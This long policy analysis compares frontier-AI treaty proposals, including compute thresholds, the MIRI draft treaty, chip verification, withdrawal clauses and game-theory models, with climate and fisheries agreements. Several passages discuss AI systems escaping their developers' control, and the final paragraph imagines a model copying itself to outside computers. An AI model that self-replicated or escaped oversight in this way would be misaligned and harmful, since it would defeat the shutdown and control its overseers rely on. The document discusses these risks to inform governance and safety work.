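After the meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither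 government has explained how it will work. Without a definition of "major", a government could break the agreement while claiming to respect it.

Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he means national rules that the two governments discuss, but they leave little room for an international regulator.

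### Calls for an international body

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents both as the beginnings of a global governance system. So far, the panel and the dialogue produce reports and discussion but set no binding limits.

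On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed going further. Their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach defined capability levels.

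*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Singapore and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, so the countries with the most advanced AI industries were missing. The call is not binding, and it leaves capability levels, inspectors' powers and the consequences of a breach to later negotiations.

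The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for stronger controls, although France was not on the list. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, mentions both responses in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He wants governments to act without waiting for a treaty by licensing AI companies, making them liable for harm, halting the most dangerous research and barring from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements.

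Some companies have also asked for an international body. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that such a body should let the world slow the development of the most advanced AI when needed. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing down would probably be good, if it were possible.

### Three detailed proposals

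Researchers have described more fully what an international body might do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would have it certify countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause dangerous projects. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, and the institute wants to ban large training runs. Its proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two MIRI researchers.

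| Proposal | What it would set | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Minimum standards for civilian AI | National regulators check companies, and an international body checks countries | Loss of access to certified countries' markets, and possibly to their AI chips |
| Safety institutes | Strict oversight above a compute threshold | An international network of the institutes | An order to pause development if the risk is unacceptable |
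| MIRI draft | A ban above a compute threshold, and monitoring of AI chips | An international agency with its own inspectors | Dispute settlement, then "protective actions" that could include destroying chips |

Certification would begin with governments agreeing on minimum standards. Each country would write these into law, and its regulator would license and inspect companies. An International AI Organization would then check whether each country's laws and regulator were good enough. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how governments supervise airlines but does not inspect every airline. Trager and colleagues think this division of labour would reassure countries with leading AI companies, because foreign inspectors would see fewer industrial secrets.

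Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. A government that exempted an uncertified ally from the rules would then risk losing its own certificate. Their scheme leaves out military AI, which they think governments will be slower to control.

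### Compute thresholds and the power to pause

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training uses more than a set number of these operations. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and therefore possibly more dangerous. Governments can also estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

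The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements usually set lower thresholds, from 10²⁵ down to 10²¹ FLOP. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models.

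Any compute threshold will become outdated as developers learn to achieve more with the same amount of computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP today would need an eighth of that in three years. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest it may need revising every couple of months.

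For this reason, Scholefield and colleagues use the threshold only to decide which projects need close oversight. For projects above it, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. The network of safety institutes could then pause a project if its risks were unacceptable, but a government would have to enforce the pause because the institutes could not do so themselves.

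The institutes would also have trouble deciding when to order a pause, because tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. High scores can also be hard to interpret. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot currently certify a model as safe.

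Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they stop a project, and he suggests tests such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts produce a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. Who bears the burden may matter more than the exact threshold, because when the tests are inconclusive, Righetti's approach would let a project continue and Miotti and Wasil's would stop it.

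### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency and apply different rules to different amounts of training:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the run in advance, and the agency can monitor or pause it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two thirds of the agency's council approve an exemption |

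The paper describes the middle band as requiring a report but not approval. In practice it comes close to requiring approval, because the agency can extend its 30-day review and refuse a training run if it does not get enough access to the data. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as much. The MIRI team chose a level at which they do not expect current methods to produce dangerous AI, but they call their numbers guesses and say they are not experts in international law.

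To limit secret training runs, the draft would also give countries 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that the agency could inspect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore do little harm alone, but 100 such groups working together with no loss of efficiency could reach the ceiling in a week.

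A 15-member council would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on it, but not the veto they hold in the Security Council. The director-general could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's council approved it.

If a country discovered a banned training run, it would have to stop the run and report it. The other members could take "protective actions" against a country that persisted. The commentary says that putting chips in a few known places would make them easier to destroy, and cites the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for striking concentrated facilities. Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. This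 goes far beyond the agreements in the earlier sections, which could exclude a non-member from trade or funding but did not threaten its property.

### Where national shares would still arise

A common ceiling avoids an argument about each country's allowance, but its burden would still differ greatly between countries. Suppose the largest training run in country A used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest in country B used 5 × 10²⁵ and the largest in country C used 10²³. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would force A to cut its largest run by a factor of 500 and B by a factor of 50, while C could still increase its largest run tenfold. The leading country would lose most of its lead, which would be hard for the United States to accept, since Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins".

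The leading country would keep one advantage, because MIRI's ceiling applies to each training run, not to a country's total computation. A country with ten times as many chips as another could do ten times as many permitted runs. A fisheries body that limited the size of boats but not their number would have a similar problem. If negotiators capped each country's total instead, they would have to choose a principle for dividing computation among countries. Shares based on existing use would favour the United States, while equal shares per person would favour India and China.

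Exemptions could also give countries different shares. MIRI's draft treaty lets the council permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A government could refuse to support the treaty without an exemption for its own industry, much as Japan and Canada obtained generous forestry rules before they ratified Kyoto.

Countries would also have to pay for inspections. MIRI's proposal would require contributions based on the scale for the UN budget, with a minimum and a maximum. That scale assigns 22 per cent to the United States and 20 per cent to China for 2025 to 2027. If the agency cost $500 million a year, the United States would owe about $110 million and China about $100 million. Splitting the cost according to the number of AI chips in each country would come closer to charging those who create the risk, and the United States would probably owe much more.

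Access to chips and to the benefits of AI may cause the hardest disputes. Under MIRI's draft, only members could own or operate chips that might be dangerous without supervision, but the section that sets the ceiling does not say how many each member should have. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body share safe AI technology, and that countries without their own experts get help monitoring companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI in July 2026. Developing countries may ask for firm promises before accepting a ceiling, as they did before agreeing to phase out CFCs.

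Taiwan complicates any such deal because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. MIRI researchers suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which international inspectors visit under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What inspectors can verify

Verifying a limit on training involves two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country uses its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues assessed methods for both tasks, on the assumption that a government might be trying hard to cheat:

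| What inspectors need to know | What they can do already | What needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Chips that reliably report their own location |
| What those chips are doing | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Secure chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and trusted computers for repeating samples of the work |
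| Whether there are hidden chips | Use intelligence and trace chip sales | Secure tracking of every chip from the factory |
| Whether a tested model is the one in use | Compare records and interview staff | Secure hardware that confirms the match without revealing the model |

Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent methods could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and could start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The other three are features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. A country could probably get around these until engineers have made considerable progress.

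A low ceiling on training compute makes compliance harder to check. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A training run just over a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would take little more than 3 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to account for almost everything the data centre did. If the ceiling were 10²⁶, the whole data centre could not exceed it in that time.

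Distributed training, in which developers spread one training run over many sites, would also make cheating easier. At the same speed, 1,600 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run of this size could fall below their intended scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between separate groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing a company's code, but they would need physical access to the equipment.

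Even perfect verification of computation would show only that a developer had kept to the technical limit. The model could still be unsafe, because the limit might no longer match the danger.

### Ending or leaving an agreement

Before accepting a limit on AI, governments would probably want to know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly covered what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

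Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise or remove a compute ceiling:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Companies could also spend the last months preparing to expand, and lobby against renewal.
- A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced enough. Governments might reject its judgement, for example because they worried more about unemployment than about losing control of AI.
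- With no rule at all, the ceiling would stay until all the parties agreed to end it, which could keep it in place after the danger had passed.

He recommends a combination in which the ceiling would stay for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for developing more powerful AI safely. Those conditions would then determine when the parties relaxed the ceiling. This postpones the most difficult decision, but governments might have better evidence by then.

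Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when an outsider began building one could resume training by the time it was ready. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten had a longer notice period.

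A member that had simply changed its mind could use the same clause if it could present its reasons as extraordinary. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty under such a clause, and governments still disagree about whether its exit was valid. A departing AI power would already have its chips and data centres, so it could begin a banned training run on the day its notice expired.

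## Which lessons carry over to AI

Climate and fisheries agreements differ from any AI agreement in several ways, but comparing them can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and finds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The same is true of climate and fisheries policies.

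### When one country can undo the others' work

If nine of ten equal countries cut their emissions, the world gets most of the benefit. But refusing to build a dangerous AI system may not protect nine countries if the tenth builds one that escapes human control.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished summed-effort problems, where the result depends on the total of all contributions, from weakest-link problems, where it depends on the smallest one. Ten villages that each maintain part of a sea wall have a weakest-link problem, because water that comes through one gap floods them all. Suppose ten countries each owe 10 units of effort and one contributes nothing. The result is 90 units out of 100 in a summed-effort problem, but 0 in a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer later allowed for mixed cases by giving the smallest contributions more weight.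 If the smallest counts in full and each of the other nine counts for a tenth, one country that contributes nothing lowers the result from 19 units to 9.

Scott Barrett uses similar categories in his book *Why Cooperate?*, as AI Impacts (2016), a research project, explains. He classes climate change as a summed-effort problem and the securing of nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem. He adds problems that one country's best effort can solve, such as deflecting an asteroid, and problems of mutual restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons. Different AI risks fit different categories:

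| Type of problem | AI example |
|---|---|
| Summed effort | Everyday fraud with AI, which each developer with good safeguards makes a little rarer |
| Weakest link | Theft or open release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Best single effort | Research on how to control advanced AI |
| Mutual restraint | Governments not using advanced AI to dominate others |

AI Impacts suggested the last two examples. A country might pay for research on controlling AI even if no other country did, much as the United States had good reason to cut CFCs alone. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that safety research can also make AI more capable, so governments may be reluctant to share it.

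Losing control of an AI system is harder to classify, because it depends on how likely each builder is to lose control. Suppose that likelihood is the same for every country that builds very powerful AI, and that one country's failure makes another's no more likely. The table shows the chance that at least one of them loses control:

| Chance for each builder | Ten countries build | Five build | One builds |
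|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |

If each AI builder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the danger falls almost in proportion to the number of builders, as it does with emissions. If the chance is 90 per cent, nine out of ten countries can stop building and hardly reduce the danger. This explains part of the disagreement about how many countries an agreement needs. MIRI's researchers put the chance very high, so they want a ban that covers everybody, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent could accept an agreement with gaps. However, if all the builders use the same methods, their systems may fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where either all the systems fail or none do, one builder is as dangerous as ten, however small the chance.

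Weakest-link problems do have the advantage that nobody can free ride. In the earlier ten-country example, cooperating costs a country 2.5. Suppose now that each country receives 10 if all ten cooperate and nothing otherwise. If the other nine cooperate, the tenth gets 7.5 by joining them and 0 by staying out. In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in these games and the most in games where only the best effort counts.

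Trust becomes the main difficulty instead. A country that cooperates loses 2.5 if any of the other nine secretly doesn't. It should cooperate only if it thinks each of them is at least 86 per cent likely to do the same. At that likelihood, the chance that all nine cooperate is about a quarter (0.86⁹), so the expected benefit is a quarter of 10, which just covers the 2.5 it puts in. Verification therefore matters even more here than for emissions.

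Countries also cannot make up for each other's shortfalls on AI as they can on emissions. If four countries cut no emissions, six others can cut more, but nine countries that already train no dangerous models cannot offset a tenth that does. They can only put pressure on the tenth or prepare to defend themselves.

### What a defector gains

The free-riding result above assumes that a defector's only gain is the cost it saves. Overfishing brings a country extra income for some years, but leading the world in AI might bring lasting military and economic power, which is a much stronger motive to cheat. A country with an overwhelming lead might also be hard to punish because it might no longer need its neighbours' cooperation, whereas Iceland had to negotiate with the same neighbours every year.

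An online essay, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the short run, a country that overfishes while the others hold back gets 4, and shared restraint gives everyone 3. Overfishing then depletes the stock, so cheating drops to 3 and shared restraint rises to 4. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, cheating stays at 4 because AI does not run out with use, the first country to build AGI may gain a permanent advantage, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead it is.

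The essay is too hopeful about fish and the climate. Years of overfishing have not made the countries that fish mackerel agree on shares, and in Barrett's basic model a country still gains by leaving a climate treaty that all the others keep. But the essay is right that the prize could be much larger for AI.

One reply is that a system nobody can control would harm its builder too. Suppose two rival countries each value shared restraint at 50, winning an AI race at 100 and losing it at −50. If the winner loses control of its system, both get −200. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. One country's average payoff is then:

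| This country | Its rival | 10% chance of losing control | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 70 | 40 |
| Holds back | Races | −65 | −80 |
| Races | Races | 2.5 | −20 |

If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, the country does better to race whatever its rival does, but at 20 per cent it does better to hold back, provided its rival does too. The change comes at about 17 per cent. At either level of risk, a country whose rival is already racing does better to join in, unless a closer race makes both countries much more careless. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, joining is a mistake only if it raises the risk above 47 per cent.

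The danger AI poses to the country building it can therefore support an agreement that both countries trust, but it gives neither a reason to stop alone. It also deters governments only if they believe the risk is high enough. Two governments facing a 20 per cent risk will both race if they think it is 5 per cent, so public evidence of AI systems escaping their developers' control could strengthen an agreement as much as a new penalty would.

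Leading the AI race may also be worth less than the competitors expect. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives. If rivals can soon copy the leader's work, the premium is small and a lead brings temporary income, as an extra catch of fish does.

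The historical record is not encouraging when the premium is large. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Countries gave up CFCs partly because they could buy other refrigerants, but a government that gave up the most advanced AI would have no equivalent substitute.

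### Chips as leverage

An AI agreement would need far fewer members than a climate treaty. The United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an article from the European think tank ECFR. They released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries. Barrett's theory predicts stable treaties of only two or three countries, which is discouraging for the climate but might be enough for the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems.

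The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated too. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal, but computing power requires chips, which are physical goods, and a few suppliers control several steps in making them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Customs officers can look for chips much as they looked for CFCs, so members of an agreement could refuse to supply outsiders.

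Smuggling could undermine such a ban, particularly if the compute threshold were low. US prosecutors have already charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. MIRI's ceiling is 10²⁴ operations, which 1,600 H100 chips could reach in 18 days. Those chips would have cost around $50 million in 2025. A ceiling of 10²⁶ would be easier to enforce, because a cheat would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, costing about $1 billion. But as developers become more efficient, they need fewer chips to get the same result. If the computation needed halved every year, 200 smuggled chips could do the work of 1,600 after three years.

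A country that cannot import AI chips can also try to make its own, which defeats the purpose of the ban. This is an important difference from the ozone treaty, under which a country cut off from CFCs had a reason to switch to substitutes, as the treaty's members wanted. China's Huawei already makes AI chips, although China still depends on foreign technology for the most advanced ones. American firms also adapted when US governments used tariffs and export controls to draw them out of China. Most rerouted their business instead of leaving, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

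The United States has the most leverage, but an agreement would have to restrain it too. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. In 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the order.

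Japan's border checks helped enforce the bluefin quotas. The United States could enforce a limit on China's AI in much the same way, but nobody has comparable power to enforce a limit on the United States.

### Could middle powers use their markets?

Middle powers are countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but little frontier AI of their own. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want them to act together, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would require independent audits and testing before release for access to their combined markets. They would also share testing facilities, report incidents to each other and agree on limits that no developer may cross. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing this agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

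A coalition of countries with a weak position in AI could still influence AI companies by making compliance with its rules a condition of market access, because the companies want its customers. Suppose a company has $100 billion in annual sales, $30 billion of it from the coalition, and testing, audits and delays would cost it $4 billion. One country that provides $2 billion of those sales could not persuade the company to comply, but the whole coalition could. If the coalition demanded a limit on training that would cost the company $60 billion, the company would do better to give up those markets. The threat of losing market access is therefore probably enough to make companies accept testing and audits, but not a halt to development.

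A market ban would also protect the coalition less than the ozone treaty's trade ban protected its members. It would keep unsafe products from the coalition's customers, but an AI system that escaped control could cause damage even in countries where it was never sold. The members would have to do without the models they excluded, and any member that stopped enforcing the ban could use them.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the whole approach is a mistake because a developer can ask the US government for help whenever a foreign rule becomes burdensome. He points to repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act. He thinks quiet technical regulation worked better when few leaders cared about AI, but now American officials watch for foreign rules and threaten retaliation. Countries that supply parts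 for AI chips have leverage, but he calls using it to stop AI development "economically suicidal". He would rather they spent their money and influence on protecting themselves, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors are more positive about this leverage, but they want countries to use it to keep their access to American AI. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible deal in which middle powers supply chips in return for access, and suggests that allies could demand a way to destroy US data centres if the United States broke the deal. These goals compete with safety rules, because a government can hardly threaten to withhold machine parts both to get the best models and to make the United States stop building them.

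Political support for LaForge and Orr's plan has grown, though. The leaders' call for control of frontier AI went from 22 signatories to more than 30 by the end of October 2026, according to PYMNTS. Britain did not join the original call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to lead efforts towards a global agreement on AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Signing a statement is easy, so the first real test will be whether these countries agree to exclude a popular model.

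### Treaties and the pace of AI

A treaty can become outdated before it takes effect. The table shows how long four agreements took to enter into force. It also asks how much computation would by then achieve what took 10²⁴ operations on the day governments adopted the text, if the requirement halved every year. That rate is only an illustration:

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Months between | Computation then needed |
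|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 16 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 27 | 2 × 10²³ |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 86 | 7 × 10²¹ |

If an AI treaty took as long as Kyoto to go from adoption to entry into force, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations to train would by then need less than 10²², the level below which MIRI's draft treaty requires no report. That period excludes Kyoto's negotiations, which took more than two years, and the further wait until 2008 for its first limits to apply. By comparison, 39 months passed between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the US order to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

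The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree on demanding limits quickly. Members of an AI agreement could copy the Protocol's rule for tightening limits without ratification and use it to lower a compute threshold. But regular updates help only after governments have agreed on the first version.

In an earlier essay, Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that governments won't reach that agreement in advance:

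1. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries on AI. It would distrust any treaty that China proposed.
2. Verification would expose secrets that both countries guard closely.
3. Governments disagree about how much AI matters, so they will not accept the same costs.
4. Their views change faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation and nearly failed when AI became a major political issue during the talks.

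Leicht expects governments to make narrow agreements after something has gone wrong. The naval powers limited their warships only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered one danger from one country, and even that did not last. Leicht therefore wants experts to write short, separate proposals now, so that leaders could adopt them at a crisis meeting. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) likewise warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

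Supporters of an early agreement answer that the crisis could be the disaster they want to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes human extinction among the risks. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people keep access to current, safe uses of AI. On this view, even a small chance of success justifies the effort, because nobody could negotiate after extinction. The plan also needs fewer governments to agree at the start than a climate treaty does.

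Governments agreed on the ozone treaty two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, which fits Leicht's account. But waiting for visible damage was survivable because the ozone layer can recover. Governments could also do a lot of good by reacting after harms such as AI-assisted fraud or a limited cyberattack. Leicht's approach is much less reassuring if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

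Events since Leicht's essay have weakened his case only slightly. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and report incidents to each other, which is more than he seemed to expect, but neither has accepted a limit. Past experience also suggests that any limit must not look like a way to keep one country ahead. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nonproliferation Treaty came only once both countries were vulnerable to each other.

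### Design choices if the comparison holds, and if it fails

The comparison could hold for some AI risks and fail for others, so negotiators may need a different design for each:

| Question | If AI resembles climate or fisheries | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does each country's restraint help on its own? | Start with willing countries and add members later | Include every country that could build the dangerous system |
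| Is the gain from cheating temporary? | Punish breaches afterwards, for example with fines or lost market access | Detect and stop a banned training run before it finishes |
| Can other countries control chips and markets? | Restrict trade with non-members and help poorer countries comply | Seek a deal that the United States and China each prefer to racing |
| Is there time to negotiate? | Agree on a broad treaty and update its limits regularly | Prepare short texts and emergency procedures in advance |

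If the comparison holds, the ozone treaty is the best model. Members could begin with testing and audits, exclude non-members from their markets and chip supplies, and delay the start until enough countries had joined to make staying out costly. They would also need a threshold that inspectors can check. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes one of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence of unusually advanced capabilities. The article cites the Strategic Foresight Group, which considers this threshold achievable as long as governments review it when algorithms improve.

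If it fails, penalties after the event are a poor basis for an agreement. The United States and China would need to see enough of each other's data centres to notice a breach within days, and be able to respond before the other gained a decisive lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss an international monopoly, in which one organisation would control the most advanced AI. Inspectors might then need less access to each country's facilities, because any advanced project outside the organisation would be a breach. But countries would lose some sovereignty, and whoever ran the organisation would hold the power they had given up.

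Countries would also have to plan for what to do if prevention failed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how to coordinate a response. He proposes that companies agree on shared procedures and tell each other in advance what they would do in an emergency and how they would decide. For example, a company could promise to warn other developers within an hour if its model copied itself to outside computers, and to shut down the copies it controlled. Cloud providers could promise to search for the rest. Such a plan could contain a system only while people were still able to shut it down.
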